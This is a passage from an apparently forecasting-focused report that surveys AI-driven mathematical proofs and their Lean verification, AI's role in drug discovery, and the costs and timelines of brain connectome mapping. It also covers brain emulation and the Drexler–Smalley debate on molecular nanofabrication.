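OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems at once. When one group solved a related question about fluids without friction, OpenAI moved agents from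 the other problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found a breakdown 88 hours after the effort began, and Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

OpenAI chose its target partly by seeing where its model was already succeeding, so the announcement is weak evidence about the problems the agents left unsolved.

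The agents also had a method developed by people to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method needed an outside force on the fluid, and that force was too irregular for the prize rules, so the remaining step was to make it smooth.

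In late October OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. This half requires showing that the theory is mathematically sound, and the other half requires showing that it predicts no massless particles. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees nothing comparable to build on for the other half and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

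In both cases, people had found a promising route, and the AI did the enormous amount of skilled work needed to follow it to the end. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be different, because Lean specialists say it contains new ideas, though mathematicians have not yet explained them.

### What has passed a check

Alpöge released that proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its shared library, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the proof. These checks leave little worry that the first announcement was simply wrong.

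Mathematicians take longer to accept a result. No person has read the whole argument, and Alpöge has not released the written version, which is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The Clay Institute will consider a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

| Result | Computer check, by late November 2026 | Acceptance by people |
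|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Complete Lean proof, certified on 21 November | Nobody has read all of it |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Complete Lean proof | The Clay Institute says the problem has "apparently been settled", but its review continues |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November) | Not yet possible in full, because a data file is missing | None outside the team |
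| Yang–Mills, first half | Lean proof of about a million lines | Five physicists convened by OpenAI are satisfied, but the written proof is still private |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results | Varies; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 |

How soon a question can close depends on the stage of completion it specifies. A question about a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis could close now, but the prize rules mean that one about the Clay prize could not close before late 2028. The median Metaculus forecaster expects "weakly general" AI to have arrived by then.

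A Lean check establishes that a proof of one exact statement is valid. Someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians care about, and according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done so for the October manuscripts as of 10 October. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), they came from a group without Lean proofs, so the error is evidence for the value of Lean checks.

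The code may also prove the intended result by a different argument from the paper's. A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the paper OpenAI published with it. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

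Lean can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had in fact done a useful literature search, finding already published solutions that were missing from Bloom's list. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalled the episode when OpenAI announced ten further results this August.

### Laboratories and clinics

Outside mathematics, it is harder to settle who discovered what. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude built on years of human work, and we can't tell from the announcement how much time AI saves in enzyme research.

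Buckmaster raised a similar question about Navier–Stokes, because he and Alpöge had kept drafts in an OpenAI coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the drafts. Such disputes make it hard to estimate how much later people would have reached a milestone without AI, even though the date it was reached stays the same. A forecaster needs that estimate before applying the same speed-up to another field.

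Drug development shows more clearly which steps AI shortens. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is probably the furthest along in development of the drugs that AI can reasonably be said to have designed. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger found the molecule using physical simulation and machine learning. In December 2025 Takeda, which now owns it, reported success in two phase 3 trials, the large studies companies run before asking regulators for approval. Some people would not count it as AI-designed, because much of the computing was conventional physics and biologists already knew about the protein it blocks.

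Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the leading example on a stricter definition, where AI picks both the protein to target and the molecule that targets it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week phase 2a trial in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was mainly designed to test safety.

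Insilico says it went from choosing the protein to choosing the molecule in about 18 months, a stage that often takes several years. The phase 2a results appeared more than three years after the first phase 1 trial began. AI had shortened a stage that was already shorter than clinical testing, and a phase 3 trial was still to come.

Hands-on skill may be another obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use chatbots and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. They attempted a series of standard procedures, such as growing cells, in a real laboratory. Four people (5.2%) in the chatbot group completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

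Because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. The models also date from mid-2025, and a trained biologist might get much more out of them than a novice does. Still, the result is a reason not to infer laboratory ability from written tests, on which chatbots were already doing very well.

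### What the successes have in common, and a case that does not fit

AI has made the most progress where answers can be checked quickly, data is plentiful, and little physical work remains. Protein structure prediction had all three advantages by 2020, but only because experimenters had spent decades building an archive of known structures. Mathematics needs no physical work, and Lean can check an enormous proof within a day. Drug trials lack all three advantages in their longest stage.

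Quick checking probably matters most, because it can partly replace data. Models had no archive of solved Millennium problems to learn from, but a model can attempt millions of easier problems and learn from the proofs that pass. This doesn't work for lung disease treatments, because each attempt requires patients and takes months.

AI has increased coding activity much more than the output of finished software, even though software also meets the conditions that should favor AI. Programmers have put billions of lines of code online, tests often run in seconds, and all the work is done at a desk. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. But releases of finished software rose by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), and downloads did not rise to match.

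If writing code became 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times as often, Amdahl's law implies that writing code was only about 36% of the work of producing a release. This figure is only illustrative, because a burst of coding activity may include many small or useless changes. But the rest of the work probably became the bottleneck. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and fit it into a working product, and users had to want it.

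So a computer has to be able to check what the milestone requires, not just some of the work. In mathematics, a valid proof is the milestone, but code that passes its tests is only part of a product. Once the goal is to understand a proof rather than just have one, mathematics also has a backlog of proofs for people to work through. At a meeting at the Royal Society in October, mathematicians complained that AI laboratories were flooding the field with papers that people can hardly read.

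A problem can be hard even when its solutions can be checked perfectly. By Epoch AI's count, 51 of the 68 Erdős problems were still open at the end of October, although all of them were precisely stated and their solutions could be checked automatically. Quick checking is a reason to expect sudden progress on some problems in a field, but it gives little indication of which ones.

For a milestone outside mathematics, a forecaster can take the written test of completion and ask which parts of it a computer could judge.

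## Measured costs and speeds: mapping every synapse in a brain

Software can check that a connectome's images are in focus, that neighbouring slices line up and that traced neurons have believable shapes. It can't yet tell reliably whether two neuron fragments belong to the same cell, so people still check by eye, and their time has been the largest expense. Brain mappers have published much of their cost and timing data, so forecasters can base calculations on it instead of relying on expert opinion alone.

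### From brain tissue to wiring diagram

A synapse is too small for an ordinary light microscope to show clearly, so most maps so far come from electron microscopes. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, and Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describe a process with roughly seven steps:

1. Fix and stain the tissue. Chemicals preserve the dead animal's brain, and a heavy metal such as osmium makes its membranes visible to the microscope. The chemicals soak in at their own pace, which costs some serial time, though weeks rather than years. The harder problem is doing this evenly through a whole mouse brain, which may be a feasibility limit.
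2. Cut it. A machine shaves the brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and collects them on tape. Some laboratories photograph the top of a block instead, shave that layer off and photograph the next. A mouse brain needs hundreds of thousands of cuts, and a damaged section leaves a gap that every wire has to cross, so reliability is the limit.
3. Photograph it. Each pixel covers a cube about 10 nanometres across, and a cubic millimetre contains a million billion such cubes. The limit is throughput.
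4. Align the images. Software shifts and stretches them until they form one solid block. The limit is computing, which money can buy.
5. Trace the neurons. Google's flood-filling networks, for example, start inside a cell and spread outwards until they meet its membrane. The limit is the quality of the software, which sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one.
6. Proofread the result. The limit is skilled labour.
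7. Find the synapses. Software already does this fairly well. What holds it back is missing information, since a grey image doesn't show which receptors a synapse has.

Proofreading gets much harder as brains get bigger, because larger neurons have longer and more tangled branches. Schons estimates 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 25 minutes each, the fly's 140,000 neurons would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of one person's full-time work. At 40 hours each, a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million working years. That is nearly 50,000 times as much proofreading as the fly needs, for 500 times as many neurons.

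### The record so far

| Tissue | Size | Published | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | About 300 neurons | 1986 | More than ten years |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | About 140,000 neurons | 2024 | More than $40 million |
| Human cortex, fragment | About 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | 1.4 petabytes of data |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | About 1 cubic millimetre, 200,000 cells | 2025 | About ten years and hundreds of researchers |

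Later maps of a species are much quicker to make than the first. In 2021 researchers finished eight more worm connectomes after two years of work, which Jain and Lichtman count as a forty-fold speed-up. The fly map is the best guide to how the money is spent, and about 95% of its cost went on proofreading, according to Balwit in *Barcoding Brains*.

The MICrONS team also recorded the activity of 76,000 of the mouse's cells before cutting up the tissue, so other scientists can compare the wiring with what the cells did. The finished map contains 523 million connections, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. The human fragment is only about 0.00007% of a brain, but researchers have already found surprises in it, including knotted axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output). Schons, however, considers fragments like these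 generally unusable for modelling until someone has proofread them.

Nobody has yet published a synapse-level map of a whole mammalian brain. Jain and Lichtman wrote in early 2026 that many laboratories were still devising a way to make one for the mouse. The nearest whole-brain result comes from a larval zebrafish. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish proofreading in 2026.

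Two larger projects are working towards a map of the whole mouse brain. Google and its partners are mapping the hippocampus, a region important for memory that makes up 2% to 3% of the mouse brain (Marini, 2024, *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*). BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. It also aims to map the human brain, but at a lower resolution. Anyone writing a forecast question about "a map of the human brain" therefore has to specify whether the map must show individual synapses.

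### Three ways to make maps cheaper

#### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes can't separate two points less than about 200 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by making the brain bigger. Scientists soak the tissue in a gel much like the absorbent material in nappies. The gel binds to the proteins, and as water enters, the gel's negative charges repel each other and the tissue swells evenly. If it grows twenty-fold in every direction, points that were 10 nanometres apart are then 200 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them. The volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre becomes four litres of gel.

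Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes and can distinguish colours, so researchers can stain particular proteins to identify the type of cell. They have already used a method called LICONN to show both wiring and molecules in the same piece of mouse brain. However, the densest published LICONN map covers about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and took 6.5 hours on one microscope. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years for a whole mouse brain.

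In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) expects faster light microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. That seems plausible, since LICONN's team used a standard instrument, but nobody has shown this performance and cost on anything close to a whole mouse brain.

#### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio, a non-profit organisation headed by Andrew Payne, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to carry genes for small protein tags into the brain. Each neuron makes a random selection of the tags, which serves as its barcode, and coloured antibodies show which tags it has. Software following a thin fibre from slice to slice can then check that the colours match, which it can't do in a grey image.

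E11 Bio's pilot in the mouse hippocampus used 18 tags. A neuron either has a given tag or lacks it, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. Among 70 million neurons, about 270 would share each barcode. Most of the time the software only needs to tell a fibre from its neighbours, so shared barcodes would mainly be a problem when an axon broke off in one region and reappeared in another. With 30 tags there would be about a billion barcodes, and around 6% of neurons would still share one if every combination were equally likely. In practice some tags will be more common than others, so the proportion would be higher.

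Payne reported that barcodes significantly improved automatic tracing, but said much work remained before E11 Bio could eliminate the proofreading bottleneck. Balwit notes that nobody yet knew how much labour the method would save.

In December 2024, E11 Bio planned to increase its image volume roughly tenfold each year and reach a whole mouse brain within five years. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so to stay on schedule the company should have mapped about half a cubic millimetre by the end of 2026 and five by the end of 2027. If the published volumes are much smaller, the 2029 target is probably out of reach.

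#### PATHFINDER

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, improves the tracing software without changing the tissue. Google trained it on thousands of neurons whose tracings people had corrected, so it has learned how real neurons branch and curve. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how much the result looks like a neuron and rejects implausible joins. According to Schons, this speeds up human proofreading about 80 times, to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

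If one person can check 67,200 cubic micrometres in an hour, as the 80-fold saving suggests, checking a whole mouse brain would still take 7.4 million hours, or about 750 people working full-time for five years. That is a large project but no longer an unrealistic one.

### Why estimates for a mouse differ by a factor of a hundred

| Estimate | Cost of a whole mouse connectome | What it assumes |
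|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | About $8 billion to $22 billion | Electron microscopes and human proofreaders |
| Schons | About $100 million | Expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER all work at full scale |
| Marblestone and Payne | About $30 million | One facility maps several brains |

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, imagined 20 electron microscopes running continuously for five years and producing about 500 petabytes of images. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million. Aligning the images and tracing the neurons would add about $800 million, according to Payne's summary, and proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

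Even that estimate was fairly optimistic about proofreading. It works out to $100 to $300 per neuron, whereas Schons puts the current price for rodents at about $1,000. At $1,000 a neuron, mapping the mouse brain would cost $70 billion.

Even if proofreading were free, Wellcome's plan would still cost about $1.1 billion. To reach the $100 million estimate, Payne also assumes that light microscopes cut the cost of imaging tenfold and that better software cuts the cost of tracing by 10 to 100 times. Imaging would then cost $30 million and tracing $8 million to $80 million, for a total of $38 million to $110 million. The $100 million estimate is therefore consistent with its assumptions, but it requires all of them to hold.

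The assumption about proofreading looks the weakest. An 80-fold saving on Wellcome's figure leaves a proofreading bill of $90 million to $260 million, which could use up the entire budget by itself. If proofreading starts at $1,000 a neuron, the same saving leaves about $875 million. So PATHFINDER as it stands is not enough, and the low estimates depend on barcodes or a better version of the software removing most of the remaining work. Schons seems to allow for this, since later in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and subsequent ones in the tens of millions.

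In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million to map the brains of five small mammals: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. The $30 million is the average cost per brain. They would spend $50 million on equipment and $100 million on running costs, and finish the first mouse by the end of the second year. If they bought the equipment early and spread the running costs evenly, they would have spent about $90 million by then. That is close to the $100 million estimate for a first map, and the average is much lower only because the later brains share the microscopes.

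These low estimates aren't independent of each other either. Payne runs E11 Bio, Adam Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind it, and $100 million is E11 Bio's target, as Balwit reports. People building a technology know it best, but they also need to persuade funders. The actual cost of mapping ten cubic millimetres would be much better evidence than any of the three totals.

The slow fall in costs so far is another reason for caution. In *State of Brain Emulation* (2025), Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent larval zebrafish connectomes. That is a 165-fold fall in nearly 40 years, or a halving roughly every five years. Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million would require a cost of $1.43 per neuron, 700 times less than proofreading now costs for rodents. At the historical rate,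 a 700-fold fall would take about 50 years.

This trend is a crude guide, because it compares different animals and includes years when few people worked on the problem. If PATHFINDER saves as much as Google believes, the price has already dropped much faster than the trend. But a forecaster who accepts $100 million by 2030 is assuming that the price will fall far faster than it has in the past.

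Payne says that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times the budget for the whole map. E11 Bio would therefore have to compress the images as they came off the microscopes and discard much of the raw data. Mistakes in the map would then be harder to fix later, because better tracing software might need the discarded data to correct them.

### From a mouse to a human

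A human brain has about 1.4 million cubic millimetres of tissue, roughly 2,800 times as much as a mouse brain. If mapping a mouse brain costs $100 million, or $200,000 per cubic millimetre, mapping a human brain at the same rate would cost $280 billion.

Schons gets about $100 billion for the first human map because he multiplies by 1,000, which is closer to the ratio of neurons (about 1,200) than to the ratio of volumes. Volume is probably the better guide once software does the proofreading, because the microscopes have to photograph everything, including the fibres and supporting cells between the neurons, and a human brain has more of this material per neuron.

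The images would be just as hard to manage. Scaling Wellcome's figure of 500 petabytes for a mouse brain up to a whole human brain gives 1.4 zettabytes (1.4 million petabytes), and scaling up the human fragment's 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre gives about 2 zettabytes. If a mouse brain produced an exabyte (1,000 petabytes), which Zanichelli and colleagues consider possible for small mammals, a human brain would produce 2.8 zettabytes. At Payne's price for cloud storage, keeping the images would cost trillions of dollars.

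Once a mouse brain had been mapped for $100 million, costs would have to fall another 28-fold to map a human brain for $10 billion. Mapping one for $1 billion would require a 280-fold fall, to about one cent per neuron. The 28-fold fall would take about 25 years if costs halved every five years, or ten if they halved every two.

The work would then take years more. Wellcome's plan for the mouse brain would take one electron microscope 100 years, so a human brain would take 280,000 years. Finishing in a decade would require 28,000 microscopes. Faster instruments would reduce that number, but someone would still have to build them and prepare the tissue. An AGI could probably proofread the whole map and might design better microscopes, but it would face the same limit on imaging speed until factories had built them.

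Barcodes may not be usable in people. Only living neurons can make the protein tags, so a donor would need to receive the viruses throughout the brain before death. An ethics committee seems very unlikely to approve that for a healthy person. Expansion microscopy and PATHFINDER work on dead tissue, so a human map would probably depend on them.

For these reasons, mapping the mouse brain and mapping the human brain need separate forecasts. E11 Bio's schedule has the mouse map finished at the end of 2029, about a year before the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system". Wellcome's 17-year timeline, counted from 2023, would finish it in 2040, between the Metaculus date and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's date. The mouse map could easily come before or after AGI, depending on whether proofreading becomes nearly free in the next few years.

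A human map is much less likely than a mouse map to come before AGI. Even if someone mapped a mouse brain for $100 million in 2030 and costs then halved every two years, a $10 billion human project could not start until about 2040. The human map would come first only if AGI were late and either costs kept falling rapidly or a funder were willing to spend far more than $10 billion.

### Why a connectome is not an emulation

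Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

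Besides the wiring, scientists building an emulation need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how readily each neuron fires and how both change with experience. Much of this depends on molecules that an electron microscope can't show. Hormones and chemicals such as dopamine can also change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its wiring.

The worm still has no faithful emulation, but it is partly a special case because its wriggling makes it hard to record. The best recordings cover only about half its neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it moves freely. A larger animal with a steadier head can be easier to record, but no method can record every neuron in a mammal. Optical microscopes can follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that the whole mouse brain would need 14 billion,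 700 times more.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120th of the speed of a real brain. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single neurons, so the model was not a copy of a human brain.

A fruit fly model from Berkeley, published the same year, did better with far less hardware because it used the real connectome. When researchers sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, activity spread through the feeding circuits much as it does in living flies. The model could not fly or learn, and most of its neurons stayed silent, but the result is good evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour.

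Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive within three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, at ten times the cost. These would be generic brains built from many individuals' data, not uploads of a particular person.

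His budget for a human emulation is also lower than the $100 billion he gives for the first human connectome, which an emulation would presumably need. The budget only makes sense if maps become much cheaper in the meantime, or if a generic emulation doesn't require a complete map.

Schons doubts that AI would shorten these dates much, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. This argument, another application of Amdahl's law, is reasonable for the human brain. It is weaker for the fly, because scientists have already mapped its wiring and more of the remaining work is fitting models to data.

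### Would brain-like AGI come before emulation?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that brain emulation would probably arrive after AGI even if brain maps were cheap. They think that the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives such as hunger and the desire for company. Nobody can measure every molecule in a brain, so anyone emulating one has to find out which details matter, and that requires understanding how the brain learns. Anyone who understood this could write the learning algorithm as an ordinary program and train it without copying anybody's synapses. Somebody would probably build brain-like AGI this way before the emulation was ready.

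If a human connectome were already finished when scientists came to understand the learning algorithm, they would have the wiring to go with it, and brain emulation might follow AGI fairly soon. Emulation could still take years if memories turned out to depend on something the connectome had missed.

On this view, mapping brains does little to speed up AGI. The wiring of an adult cortex is like the weights of a trained neural network, which show what the network has learned more readily than how it learned it. A map would be more useful for understanding the drives, because they probably depend on many specific circuits that it would show. In a similar argument addressed to Congress, Marblestone and Payne say that a map of the circuits that reward cooperation and restrain impulses could help researchers design the goals of AI systems.

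The argument is strongest if scientists must understand a brain before they can emulate it, but they might not have to. With enough recordings, a team could adjust a model until its activity matched a real brain's without learning why it worked, much as engineers train neural networks they don't understand. Zanichelli and colleagues want to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, partly to test which details an emulation can leave out. Fitting a model this way could work for a fly, but for a human it would need recordings that nobody knows how to make, so understanding may be the only practical route there.

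AGI may also come from language models, which owe little to recent neuroscience. In that case it wouldn't matter whether understanding the brain led to AGI or to emulation first, because AGI would already exist.

A separate argument, made in 2026, is that emulation will matter little to the arrival of AGI even if it works. By a rough calculation, one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It would run at no more than about five times human speed. Hiring the original person or using an AGI would cost far less. An AGI would also probably take about a year or longer to produce emulations, because neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature and scientists would want to test the method on a mouse before scanning a person.

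The cost estimate is the easiest part to dispute because it is based on a fairly detailed electrical model of every neuron. A simpler model might do the same job on far fewer chips. Emulations might also be worth their price if governments stopped AI development for several years and wanted digital minds with human values. According to the argument, this is possible but unlikely.

If funders find the argument convincing, they have little reason to pay for a human emulation before AGI arrives, which makes emulation even less likely to come first. They would still have almost as much reason to fund a mouse connectome, because neuroscientists want one to study memory, mental illness and the brain's reward circuits, and none of that work requires an emulation.

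## Physical calculation and laboratory demonstrations: building things atom by atom

Molecular nanofabrication means building useful products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. Nobody has made a product this way, so nobody can quote a price per gram comparable to the price per neuron that brain mappers can quote. Forecasters have to work from physical calculations, the best known of which date from 1992, and from laboratory demonstrations that involve a few atoms at a time.

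### What counts as molecular nanofabrication

Several existing technologies make very small or very exact structures without choosing where each piece goes:

- Chip-makers use light to print patterns on silicon, then add or remove material in layers. They control where a region of material goes, but not where each atom in it goes.
- Ordinary chemistry makes molecules with every atom in its proper place. But the ingredients meet by drifting about in a liquid or gas, so a chemist can choose the conditions but not the spot where two molecules react.
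- DNA origami uses short strands of DNA to fold a long strand into a planned shape. The strands find their own places by matching sequences.
- Designed proteins also fold into shape by themselves.

Another common name for the technology is atomically precise manufacturing. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review by the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, uses the term only for programmable manufacturing of objects big enough to see and handle, which excludes DNA origami and carbon nanotubes.

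The standard can also be much lower or higher than that. The lowest level in one set of definitions from 2022 is nanoscale machines that assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Living cells have met this standard for billions of years, because their ribosomes join amino acids into proteins. The highest level is a system that makes a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of goods every three days. A forecast about "nanotechnology" could mean either.

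### Drexler's nanofactory

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which imagined tiny "assemblers" that could build almost anything. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, describes something closer to an ordinary factory that would fit on a desk. It would work roughly like this:

1. Nanoscale devices bind simple molecules from a supply, so that each one faces a known way.
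2. Conveyors carry the molecules through a vacuum to positioning devices.
3. A positioning device presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece, and a bond forms there. This is mechanosynthesis, making or breaking chemical bonds by moving reactive molecules into position mechanically.
4. Larger machines join the small parts into bigger ones, and so on up to a finished product.

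Drexler calculated that such devices could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and that each could perform more than a million operations a second. Working in parallel, they would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A factory could double its machinery in the same time.

A smaller arm can repeat a movement more often because it has less distance to travel. If a moving part shrinks by a factor of a million, it can repeat its movement a million times as often, and output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor.

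Drexler considers the phrase "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation. His machines would handle molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. This distinction was the first issue in his dispute with Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes.

### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

In 2001, Smalley asked in *Scientific American* how soon Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would arrive, and answered "never". Drexler and several colleagues published a rebuttal that year. In 2003, the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between the two men, which Baum introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

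Smalley first argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, which would take many tiny manipulators at once. Because the manipulators would themselves be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. He wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. Drexler answered in an open letter that nobody had proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise reactions without them, because the atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours.

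Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it to raise a new objection. Enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make only things that survive in water. Biology has never made a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioners would bring the ingredients together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could do some of the work of a solvent. In 2004 he added that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Smalley's objection looks weak, because manufacturers already grow silicon and diamond from gases, although not one molecule at a time.

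Smalley's best argument was that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but mostly not the intended one, because the atoms have to follow one particular path among a great many. Drexler answered that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer can change the position, the ingredients or the neighbouring groups, or aim for a different product. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would also prevent most side reactions. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Their letters could not settle the dispute, because it depends on how many reactions succeed when somebody tries them.

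He also asked how a self-copying machine would notice damage and correct its own errors. Drexler referred him to engineering remedies such as backup computers and parts. That is sensible, but it works only if parts fail rarely enough for the backups to keep up.

Smalley and Drexler were partly arguing about different machines. Smalley kept returning to the self-copying robots of *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler defended the factory described in *Nanosystems*. None of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was possible.

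### What the 2006 review accepted

Congress asked the US National Research Council to judge whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in its review of the national nanotechnology programme, followed a workshop of experts in February 2005.

The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science and identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations. It also noted that many scientists expect people eventually to build nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up. But it did not think calculation alone could show what such a factory would achieve. It concluded that the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theory.

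The lack of a published refutation is only weak evidence that the design would work, though supporters sometimes cite it. A chemist who thinks *Nanosystems* is wrong has little to gain from spending a year proving it, and a general proof of impossibility would be very hard to write.

### Moving atoms with a microscope

Most of the relevant experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current between them. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM published a method for dragging single atoms across a surface with the tip, which they had used to spell "IBM" in 35 xenon atoms. Xenon barely sticks to metal, so they could arrange the atoms without bonding them.

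By 1996 other researchers were using the tip to knock hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface in patterns. Each missing hydrogen leaves a silicon atom ready to bond, and scientists now use such patterns to place single phosphorus atoms for experimental quantum devices. The tip removes the hydrogen with electrons rather than by pressing. Purely mechanical bonding came in 2003, the year of the last Drexler–Smalley letters, when a team in Japan pressed a probe into silicon, removed one chosen atom and put an atom back in the gap. In 2017 a Canadian group used mechanical contact to return single hydrogen atoms to silicon, which let them erase mistakes. All these results appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

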